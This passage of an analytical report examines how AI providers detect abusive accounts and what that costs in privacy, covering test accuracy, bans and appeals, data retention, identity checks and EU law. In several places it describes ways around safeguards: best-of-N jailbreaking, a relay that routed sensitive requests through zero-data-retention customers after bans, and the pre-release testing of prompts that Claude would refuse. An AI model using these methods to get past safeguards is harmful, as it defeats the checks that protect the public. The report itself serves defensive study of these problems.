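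Adding logarithms gives the same answer. The starting odds are 1 to 999, the first test's ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, and the second's is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. In base-10 logarithms, the sum is −3.000 + 1.954 + 1.602 = 0.556, which corresponds to odds of 3.6 to 1, or a probability of 78 percent.

A negative result also counts as evidence. The second test clears 180 of the abusive accounts and about 9,790 of the innocent ones, so an account that only the first test flagged has a 1.8 percent chance of being abusive.

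The second test also reduces review time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, checking every account the first test flagged would take 1,815 hours, while checking only those that both tests flagged would take about 153 hours. But requiring both flags means the provider misses 280 of the 1,000 abusive accounts instead of 100.

### When two tests make the same mistake

This calculation works only if the tests' errors are independent, which is seldom true of tests of the same behaviour. For example, a shop that schedules an hourly stock report will trigger both a test for activity all night and a test for requests at regular intervals.

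The second test can wrongly flag 2 percent of all innocent accounts but a much larger share of those the first test wrongly flagged. The table shows the effect of this overlap, assuming the tests still catch the same 720 abusive accounts.

| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | Innocent accounts flagged by both | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (independent) | About 200 | 78 percent |
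| 10 percent | 999 | 42 percent |
| 50 percent | 4,995 | 13 percent |
| 100 percent | 9,990 | 7 percent |

In the last row, the second test makes matters slightly worse, because it drops 180 abusive accounts without clearing a single innocent one.

A provider that assumed independence would calculate 78 percent in every row. If the true overlap were 50 percent and the provider banned every account that both tests flagged, it would close 4,995 innocent accounts while expecting to close about 200. Adding more tests of the same kind increases the provider's confidence without improving its accuracy. If a third test had the same error rates as the second and flagged the same accounts, the formula would give a 99 percent chance that each one was abusive, even though the provider had learned nothing new.

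To avoid this, the provider can measure the second test on accounts the first has already flagged. With a 50 percent overlap, the correct ratio is 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6, not 40, and the second test's weight falls from 1.602 to 0.204. The provider can also choose tests that draw on different records, such as payment details and the content of requests, or train one model on all the signals so that it learns which ones overlap.

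Each of these remedies needs accounts whose true status the provider knows. Most of those accounts come from the provider's own past investigations, so the data omit operations it has never caught. Different tests can also miss the same abusive accounts, because an operator careful enough to evade the first test may also evade the second. When that happens, adding tests recovers fewer missed accounts than one would expect from their separate recall figures.

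### Responses short of a ban

A provider should not ban accounts flagged with 8 percent precision, but it could reasonably ask their owners for more information or limit what the accounts can do. These responses differ in how much they burden innocent users and how much they hinder an operator.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Cost to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Slower limits | Delays, and perhaps a broken product | Small if a large pool can share the work |
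| Blocked request | One failed task | Time spent rewording or dividing the task |
| Identity check | Time, personal data, and lost access for people without suitable documents | A real or stolen identity for each account |
| No access to the strongest models | Less help with legitimate specialist work | A weaker model or a move to another provider |
| Ban on one account | Lost access to a tool or product | The price of a new account |
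| Ban on the whole cluster | The same loss for everyone wrongly linked | Replacing many accounts at once |

Per-account request limits work best against operators with few accounts. They would have had little effect on Moonshot, which needed only about six requests per day from each account in its pool.

According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company usually starts with a warning or a blocked reply for individual users and reserves bans for "egregious behavior". Unusually heavy use and shared API keys can also lead to a warning, according to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*. A warning lets an honest business secure its key or fix a script that sends too many requests, but it also alerts a malicious operator that the provider has noticed the account.

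Identity checks let a provider act on weaker evidence. Anthropic can demand one when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Suppose the provider in the earlier example sent a check to all 10,890 accounts that its first test flagged, and 95 percent of the innocent owners passed. About 500 innocent people would lose access, compared with 9,990 if the provider had banned every flagged account. But the other 9,490 would have to hand over identity data because they were wrongly flagged, a burden that a count of wrongful bans leaves out.

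Some operators can pass these checks. GTG-50020, the criminal group that stockpiled accounts, sent victims to lookalike websites that relayed another service's real identity check. After a victim completed the check, the group took over the verified session. A provider that treated a passed check as proof of innocence would trust such an account too much.

Restricting access to the strongest models helps when the content of a user's work does not reveal its purpose. Anthropic reviewed the accounts of researchers who were redesigning toxins, which it said could lead to either medicines or poisons. It concluded that classifiers cannot reliably identify such users' intent, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users in trusted access programs.

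Stronger safeguards on one model can push operators towards others. According to Anthropic, the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. Zhipu gave up on Fable after the model's safeguards degraded the results, but its employees continued the campaign with an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

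A provider can also avoid judging intent by enforcing a simpler rule. Anthropic banned two of the toxin researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region. A location rule is easier to apply consistently than a judgement about someone's research, but it is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science.

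### Banning now or watching longer

Even when investigators are confident that an account belongs to an operation, they may leave it open for a while to find the rest of the operation. In 2018, Chad Greene, then Facebook's director of security, said his team tended to wait while it was still learning about a campaign, and closed the accounts when further work produced little new information.

The main argument for waiting is that a partial ban warns the operator, who can then change the payment cards and habits of the remaining accounts before the provider has connected them. Traffic can also move to a second pool, as Alibaba's did. Meta removes whole networks at once because it believes this makes it harder for them to return. It reports removing more than 200 since 2017, but that count does not show how many returned.

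Investigation can also reveal parts of an operation outside the provider's service. Anthropic's internal systems flagged an account that an Istanbul technology company used to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. Investigators used evidence from the account to map a network of roughly a thousand fake X accounts and a false news site called "Malaysia Pulse". Anthropic does not say how long this took or whether the account stayed active during the work, so it is unclear whether the mapping required delaying action against the account.

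Waiting to ban an account lets the operation keep harming people, with the provider's knowledge and possibly with its model's help. If the operation does the same amount of harm each day, a ten-day delay reduces the total only if the later ban keeps the operators out for more than ten days longer than an immediate ban would have. Even then, people are defrauded during those ten days so that others can be protected later.

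An early ban can prevent the harm altogether. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets. Waiting might have revealed more about the customers, but it would have given the developer time to finish the system.

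Greene's team acted immediately if someone might be in physical danger, for example because an attacker was trying to find out where a person was. It also removed amateurs' accounts quickly, since it expected to find them again, and spent longer on skilled groups. An approaching event could justify acting early or waiting. Facebook removed the 32 pages and accounts early because of an upcoming event, but it noted that waiting until just before an event could leave the operators too little time to regroup.

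A provider can leave an account open while it investigates and still block the most harmful replies or warn likely victims through another company. Either step may alert the operator, though a refused request reveals less than a closed account because models also refuse many innocent requests. If a scam is taking money from people every day, the provider has little reason to delay closing the account more than briefly unless investigators can name what they still expect to find.

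### Tips between organisations

Many investigations begin with information from outside. The table compares three cases and what each side was in a position to see.

| Tip | What the sender could see | What the recipient could see |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp to OpenAI, on scams run from Cambodia | Accounts, phone numbers and complaints from users | Drafts, forged documents and records of workers' debts |
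| OpenAI to Anthropic, on a campaign in Kenya | A banned actor returning to its own service | Batches of 50 tweets and the instructions behind them |
| INPACT to Anthropic, on the Central African Republic | A radio station's history and the people around it | Staff contracts, article scores and forged government documents |

OpenAI has not disclosed what WhatsApp's lead contained. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that it normally cannot read them, but it can see how accounts behave and which ones users report. OpenAI could read what scammers asked ChatGPT to write or translate. Neither company could see the bank transfers, so OpenAI had to rely on the scammers' own messages for evidence of losses, as it did with Date Bait.

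In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its own platform. Anthropic then found the account that was producing tweets praising the energy minister. OpenAI could recognise the returning actor from a history that Anthropic did not have, but it could not see the actor's work on Claude.

INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, showed that Wagner had created and funded the radio station Lengo Songo in 2017, and independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. The project had no access to the Claude account that a Russian-speaking operator was using to write contracts for the station's staff. Anthropic says INPACT's tip led it to start its review.

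Tips help partly because they raise the base rate. Suppose a tip directs a provider to a group in which one account in ten is abusive, instead of one in a thousand. The first test from the earlier example, unchanged, would then have a precision of 91 percent.

A tip can also repeat a mistake. If two companies both suspect an account because it uses the same VPN server, their agreement adds very little evidence. If one bans the account on the other's advice, and the other treats that ban as confirmation, they have counted one piece of evidence twice. Facebook said it vetted the source even when information came from the police. It also found that bringing in more partners made it harder for everyone to act at the same time.

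Companies have started to formalise this cooperation. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) announced a voluntary anti-scam accord in March 2026. Its members include Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the dating company Match Group. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in 2025. In a separate joint operation with police forces, it disabled more than 150,000 accounts, and the Royal Thai Police made 21 arrests.

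### What the ban figures show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals. The earlier rows below come from its figures for July–December 2024, January–June 2025 and July–December 2025. The last column is successful appeals divided by total appeals in the same period.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 percent |
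| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9 percent |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 percent |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 percent |

From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals rose about twenty-fivefold. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's decisions became less accurate as it banned more accounts. But it may also have become more willing to reverse bans, or innocent users may have become more likely to appeal. The totals include bans for every reason, such as use from an unsupported country, so they do not show what happened to organised abuse.

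These figures are also consistent with a wide range of error rates. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.4 percent of its bans. If wrongly banned users appealed no more often than everyone else, the 10.6 percent success rate would apply to all 11.4 million bans, or about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably between these two, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than operators with many spare accounts. It could be higher if Anthropic also rejects many valid appeals.

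Social platforms reverse a larger share of their decisions. *DSA appeals*, an analysis of official EU data for the second half of 2025, found that very large platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1 percent of decisions in the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. These complaints cover many kinds of moderation, and the platforms define a complaint differently, so the figure is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's appeals are too strict.

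OpenAI's public figures are harder to use. Its *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. The company also files reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, these reports count warnings as suspensions of service and may count several actions against one piece of content, so readers cannot treat the number of suspensions as the number of accounts it closed.

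OpenAI acknowledged that a fault caused it to suspend some users' accounts incorrectly on 5 June 2026, and it restored their access the same day, according to a copy of its status notices in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). The notices do not give the number of people affected. Later that month, a customer of more than three years complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, that every appeal had received an automated reply. One unverified complaint cannot show how common this is, but an automatic appeal that repeats the checks that produced the ban will tend to repeat the mistake.

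### Who comes back, and which errors remain unpublished

Some operators return after bans. OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign called "Stop News" in October 2024 and reported a year later that it had banned another set of the operation's accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) adds that the actor had used other companies' AI tools to make videos. After closing the Bangladeshi news fabricator's 29 accounts, Anthropic said it expected the person to try again.

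These examples don't show how often banned operators return. Providers can report only the returns they recognise, and an operator who comes back with new cards, prompts and working hours may look like a new customer. OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but it did not say how many later came back. A ban may still be worthwhile if the operator returns, because it interrupts the work and makes the operator pay for new accounts.

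Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the recall, false positive rate or precision of its system for finding organised abuse. They also don't publish how often they link an innocent account to a cluster, how many users who never appealed were banned by mistake, or what share of banned operators return.

EU law requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated content moderation, according to the European Commission. However, Anthropic's EU report covers only parts of its chat product, and OpenAI's list of covered services does not include its API. Error rates for the covered services would not show how accurately either company detects a reseller relay that works through the API. OpenAI faces stricter EU duties for ChatGPT from January 2027, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

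A provider could fairly easily estimate the share of its bans that are wrong by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed. If the reviewers found that 5 percent of 1,000 sampled bans were wrong, the estimate would usually be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Recall, the share of abusive accounts that the provider catches, is much harder to measure. If one open account in a thousand is abusive, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one, so reviewers would have to examine a great many innocent customers' accounts to learn how much abuse the provider had missed.

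## What the monitoring costs in privacy

Providers look for organised abuse in records that mostly belong to innocent customers. How much privacy those customers lose depends on the kind of record. A list of login times reveals much less about someone than a year of conversations with a chatbot.

### What each signal exposes

The table shows roughly what each signal requires. The third column lists estimates of how long the data stays useful for detection, which may differ from how long a company keeps it.

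| Data | What it can reveal about an innocent user | How long detection needs it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | Name, employer, and who shares a card | While the account is open, and after a ban to recognise a returning operator | The provider and payment companies |
| Network and device identifiers | Rough location, travel and workplace | Weeks, because addresses change hands | The provider and its network suppliers |
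| Request times | Working hours, sleep and holidays | Weeks | The provider |
| Typing and pointer movements | A recognisable typing rhythm, possibly a disability | Minutes, if the provider keeps only the result | The provider, sometimes a bot-detection company |
| Stored exchanges | Health, debts, relationships, trade secrets and other people's data | Days to months | Automated systems, some reviewers, sometimes courts |
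| Identity documents | Legal name, face, birth date and nationality | Until the check and any appeal are over | A verification company, sometimes the provider |

Records that seem harmless reveal more when combined. For example, request times and network addresses together can show that someone has started spending nights somewhere else, which neither would show alone.

Stored exchanges reveal the most about users, and keeping them longer also helps detection the most. Suppose an operation's only incriminating request is for a monthly report to its boss. A 30-day log would always contain the latest request, while a 7-day log would contain one only about 23 percent of the time. But the longer log would also hold about four times as many conversations from innocent people.

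### How long providers keep conversations

The table summarises three sets of terms. The first two come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and the third comes from OpenAI's guide for developers.

| Service | Ordinary exchanges | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
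| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it, or if reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or anyone else from harm |

Other services had comparable terms in 2025. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. Google kept exchanges with its Gemini API for 55 days to look for abuse, and kept conversations from its Gemini app for up to three years if human reviewers had read them.

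Anthropic keeps the scores its safety systems give a flagged conversation for up to seven years, but the conversation itself for only two. It can therefore hold a record that a conversation was flagged as suspicious for up to five years after deleting the text. Deleting the text sooner protects the user's privacy, but a reviewer can then no longer check whether the score was a mistake.

A provider can't always keep its promise to delete conversations. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times. The order lasted several months. It did not affect API customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had not stored their content. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* warns that people discuss legal and health concerns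 with chatbots as if the conversations were private.

### Zero data retention and the relay that used it

Even for customers with zero data retention, a provider can examine each exchange as it happens. Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers and, according to its *API and data retention*, may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report.

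The exchanges that disappear are therefore mostly the ones that looked harmless at the time. This is a problem when an operation divides its work into harmless-looking pieces, because investigators who later become suspicious cannot put the pieces together.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a relay platform that used a zero data retention service to hide the content of requests from dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Some of the researchers were associated with military institutions. The platform sent the requests through servers in the United States.

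The platform's developers were less careful with their own work. They used Claude through resellers and fake accounts without zero data retention, and had Claude write much of the code that sent sensitive requests to more permissive models. Before releasing a new version, they ran a test that failed if Claude received a request it would normally refuse. Anthropic could see this development work, which probably explains how it knew so much about the platform. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found in May 2026, the researchers continued to reach Claude through customers with zero data retention.

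Anthropic concluded that providing its most sensitive capabilities safely requires evidence of who users are and "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention". The case partly supports this, because a provider that cannot review a relay's past traffic may have to rely on the relay's developers making mistakes elsewhere. But the relay was an intermediary serving strangers, so the case is a weak reason to store the conversations of a hospital whose own doctors use the model. A provider could instead refuse zero data retention to customers who resell access, or require them to identify their users. OpenAI already makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' compliance with its rules, but a dishonest intermediary would have no reason to enforce them.

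Businesses have good reasons to want AI providers to store none of their data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what Anthropic heard from more than 100 of them. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They have staff trained and cleared to review such data, while a provider's reviewers are outsiders. They also have to notify clients and update contracts for each additional company that stores their data. A law firm may worry that a client's secrets will be harder to keep out of court if a technology company has a copy.

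Health privacy law does not necessarily prevent an AI provider from retaining data. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion. A hospital may still prefer zero data retention, so that there is no stored copy to steal or subpoena.

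### New terms for the strongest models

Anthropic changed its terms on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days of data retention for these models and their successors, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including when customers use them through another company's cloud. Customers could keep zero data retention for older models.

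Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the reasoning for retaining data with the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Any single attempt may look like an odd question, but the whole series shows a deliberate attack. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be detectable only across many requests.

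By default, no Anthropic employee can read this stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and they cannot alter the log that records their access. These controls should deter casual snooping, but how well they protect privacy also depends on how often the automated system flags innocent conversations, and customers cannot see how often that happens.

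OpenAI took the opposite position on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It agreed that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions but said it could look for them without its staff seeing the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) directly contrasted this approach with Anthropic's policy. Under the new system, OpenAI would learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem. A customer could share the underlying exchanges to contest a decision, so an innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to clear its name.

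OpenAI also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention for a particular model and customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, and can then store and review the exchanges its classifiers flag. This policy is more narrowly targeted at suspected misuse than Anthropic's June rule, but an operator who receives the notice can move to another account before the next request.

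In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets eligible organisations use its strongest models while keeping the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. The system entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic's software searches the stored data for misuse and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff can review them.

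This arrangement suits a bank whose API key has been stolen, because the bank wants to stop the thief. It would work badly if the customer were a company secretly running a relay, since the alert would go to the people running it. Limiting the system to eligible organisations should keep many such companies out, as long as the eligibility checks can detect a front company.

Some customers temporarily received zero data retention for Fable models. On Amazon's cloud, this arrangement covers internal use until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Other customers there must let Amazon keep their exchanges for human safety review, but Amazon doesn't have to share them with Anthropic.

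Large businesses gained the most from these changes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applies to other subscribers using the strongest models, and that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue. Some of this difference has a practical reason, since an individual rarely has a cloud account in which to keep monitoring data. But a person discussing a serious illness from a personal account may need privacy as much as a bank does, and has far less power to negotiate for it.

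### How far investigators can see

Anthropic's September report shows how much a provider can learn about users once its staff investigate their accounts. The staff could often infer a user's job. One user was a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, and another said they were a defence editor with a team of three. In the distillation cases, account metadata had already led Anthropic to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

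Anthropic's 30-day review of activity linked to hostile state institutions found mostly ordinary civilian science. These researchers may have broken Anthropic's location rules, but most had their work examined without being suspected of anything more dangerous. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its published cases, saying that it did not claim they intended harm and that naming them could put them at risk of harm. It shared findings from at least one of these cases with government authorities, but did not say whether the findings included names.

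Many people whose data reached Anthropic, including the engineer whose code and credentials Moonshot forwarded, had never chosen to use Claude. DeepSeek forwarded requests that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data, and in doing so sent the names, contact details and company information of hundreds of people.

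The monitoring also exposed data about people who had not used any chatbot. A Moonshot user whom Anthropic considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military submitted data about one person from surveillance cameras around Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. That person almost certainly did not know that the data had gone to Moonshot, let alone to an American company. Another user, linked to Iran, analysed the messages and social connections of a private Telegram group with 244 members.

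Anthropic argues that such searches let providers discover threats that governments and international organisations would miss. The surveillance cases support this, because few outsiders could otherwise have learned about them. They also illustrate a strong civil liberties objection. The same search exposes the people under surveillance a second time, and a private company decides, without asking a judge, which institutions count as hostile and whose work to examine. Deleting the victims' data promptly would reduce the harm to them, but investigators may want to keep it as evidence against the people watching them.

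### Identity checks

A provider could store less content if it knew more about its customers, but identity checks create their own collection of sensitive data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify their identity when they are suspected of reselling, when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that OpenAI occasionally asks users for government identification and makes no exceptions.

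Anthropic asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. A business must also provide its registration details. A company called Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not copy the images or use them to train models.

The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 also covers facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that software can compare with a photo. If a template is stolen, the user cannot change their face as they could a password or card number. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that these templates may count as biometric information under US state laws.

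Documents can still be exposed when a specialist company stores them. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach involving a customer-service contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the contractor had used to review appeals about users' ages. In 2024, 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, a company that checked identities for services including TikTok and Uber, had left administrator credentials exposed online for more than a year. Neither incident involved Persona, but the Discord breach shows that people who appeal a decision may face an extra risk because someone has to look at their documents again.

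Some legitimate users have no acceptable document. Anthropic refuses digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs, expired documents and student cards, which excludes some refugees and some people who have just lost a passport. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official ID. An organised group can steal a verified session, as GTG-50020 did, or pay someone to take the selfie. The check still makes it harder to register thousands of accounts, but a provider needs another way for honest people without documents to keep their access.

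### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process personal data without consent if the company has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. The regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so providers should easily meet the first of these conditions.

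Necessity is harder to show. If OpenAI's system works as well as the company hopes, or if Anthropic's customers can safely keep monitoring data themselves, a provider will have a weaker case that its own staff need access to the stored exchanges. Neither company has published results showing that its new system detects as much abuse as ordinary retention does. Until they do, a provider can reasonably argue that the alternatives are unproven, particularly for individuals who have nowhere to store the data.

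A related principle, data minimisation, limits companies to data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for their purpose. This favours working in stages. If payment records show that two accounts have nothing in common, an investigator does not need to read their conversations to look for a link. A provider can still retain content, but it is under pressure to explain why it needs to keep it for 30 days rather than 10, or why it needs to keep a safety score for seven years.

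The balancing test also depends on what users expect. Someone who pays for an API may expect fraud monitoring, while a patient whose doctor uses a transcription app may not know which model the app uses. Under an API contract, Anthropic is normally a data processor, which handles data on the customer's instructions. When it examines the data to enforce its own rules, it may become a controller for that purpose, which would give it direct legal duties to the patient.

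The GDPR applies stricter rules to biometric data that identifies someone, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify processing it. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that Anthropic lists consent among its legal bases for such checks when they help prevent fraud and abuse. A critic named Chib objected that consent under the GDPR is valid "only … where refusal carries no detriment" and that the policy does not explain what happens to people who refuse. Anthropic's September report says that suspected resellers and users in unsupported countries are banned if they fail a required check, which partly answers the second point but strengthens the first. Offering a way to verify without a face scan would make consent to the scan more credible.

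The regulation also restricts decisions made solely by automated systems if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a free chatbot account might not qualify, but losing a tool that a small business runs on could. There are exceptions, such as for decisions necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A provider may therefore get less legal protection than it expects from a reviewer who always follows the abuse score.

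### When a provider tells the police

Users can be arrested, not just lose their accounts, if a provider reports them to the police. In October 2026, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly threatened in a Claude chat to "shoot up" their office. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had alerted the police. According to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the arrest report described an automated flag followed by human review, though Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

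Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two such referrals within six weeks, the other concerning an alleged threat against Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa criticised the company for publishing no threshold for either. A provider can reasonably reply that a precise threshold would help people stay just below it, and that waiting for certainty could lead to deaths. It could still publish the general criteria, who makes the decision and how many reports it files. Without this information, people may avoid asking a chatbot about violent thoughts, even when they want help controlling them.

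Both cases involved threats of violence, which US law treats differently from most fraud. The Stored Communications Act generally prevents companies that carry or store the public's communications from voluntarily disclosing the content to the government. One exception allows disclosure in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and another allows it when necessary to protect the company's rights or property. Courts have not settled how the law applies to chatbots, where one party to the conversation is the company's own software.

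A credible threat to shoot people fits the emergency exception much better than a romance scam does. A provider that finds a scam may argue that users consented to disclosure by accepting its terms, but few users read those terms closely. It can also tell police that a scam exists and wait for a warrant before handing over conversations. Waiting protects users' rights, though victims may lose more money in the meantime.

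In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to notify authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Ordinary fraud does not automatically meet that standard, but a scam centre that detains its workers might. The danger to those workers could therefore be the strongest legal reason to report the centre.

### Scam workers who are victims

In OpenAI's Poipet investigation, the same accounts that recorded workers' fines and debts also contained evidence of fraud against other people. Reporting the accounts could lead police to free the workers or to arrest them, and investigators reading translated chats may not be able to predict which. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil's conversations as "Ella" would have looked like those of a willing scammer to someone who did not know he had been trafficked.

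Under international guidance on trafficking, states should not punish victims for crimes they were forced to commit, and European law requires countries to let their authorities choose not to prosecute them. These protections work only if someone recognises the person as a victim, and they don't prevent corrupt local officials from warning a compound's managers.

Identity checks could make this worse. A manager who controls workers' passports could use them to verify accounts and force the workers to take the required selfies. The provider would then have a victim's real name and face for each account, and no record of the manager.

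A provider can reduce the danger by stating in any referral that the account holders may be captives and by including the evidence of debts, detention and escape attempts. It can also ask an anti-trafficking organisation which authorities are safe to contact. Police can often start investigating a compound if they know its location and its managers' names, so the first report may not need to name the people typing the messages.

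## Ways to detect operations with less personal data

A provider has options between storing every conversation and storing none. It can have a model summarise conversations so that staff do not read them, or keep measurements of a text and delete the words. It can let users show that they are within a limit without identifying themselves, or compare records with another company without revealing its customer list. Each method hides some of the evidence that exposes hybrid operations.

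### Machine summaries in place of human readers

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. The research version works in five steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into an embedding and groups similar ones.
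3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. Another check by a model removes summaries that could identify a person or a small organisation.

Analysts see only the titles and summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it assigned 84 percent correctly. Some of those topics overlapped, and Claude's tendency to avoid writing harmful examples probably lowered the quality of the test.

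To test privacy, a model acting as auditor checked 5,000 real conversations at each stage for information that could identify a person or a small group. It found such information in about 10 percent of the original conversations, about 1.5 percent after the first step, and none of the final summaries. The auditor had been right 98 percent of the time on examples with known answers.

Clio also found coordinated abuse. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. A third set of accounts was reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their text enough to evade a search for matching words.

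However, Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that the company uses a different version of Clio for safety work. It skips steps 3 and 5, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts. The finding of no private information in the final summaries therefore doesn't apply to this version. The closest published figure is the 1.5 percent after the first step, which for 100,000 conversations would mean about 1,500 answers that reveal private information.

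### Small groups and small operations

Anthropic had a practical reason to skip the minimum group size. With a minimum of 50 accounts, the system would drop a group made up only of GTG-54006's 29 accounts, which produced the fake Bangladeshi news. It would also drop LKM Company, which supplied about 70 fake news sites from one account. If enough honest users made similar requests, the system would keep the group, but the group's summary might mention only requests for headlines in Bengali.

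Sampling makes small operations even harder to detect. If a run covered 1 percent of conversations, and each of GTG-54006's roughly 100 batches was a separate conversation, the sample would contain about one batch.

Removing private details also removes evidence. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clio instructs the model to leave out proper nouns, including the names of people and places. A summary would then show that someone wanted a romantic message translated, but not that the same account had sent it to eleven men with different names.

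Liu and colleagues, who work at Google, designed a successor with a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the output. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, *M* the method that summarises them, and *E* any set of possible results. The method must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

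Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding one conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent. Urania adds random noise to the size of each group, skips groups that then fall below a threshold, and writes summaries using only keywords from a prepared list. Urania was more robust than a simplified copy of Clio in the researchers' own privacy test.

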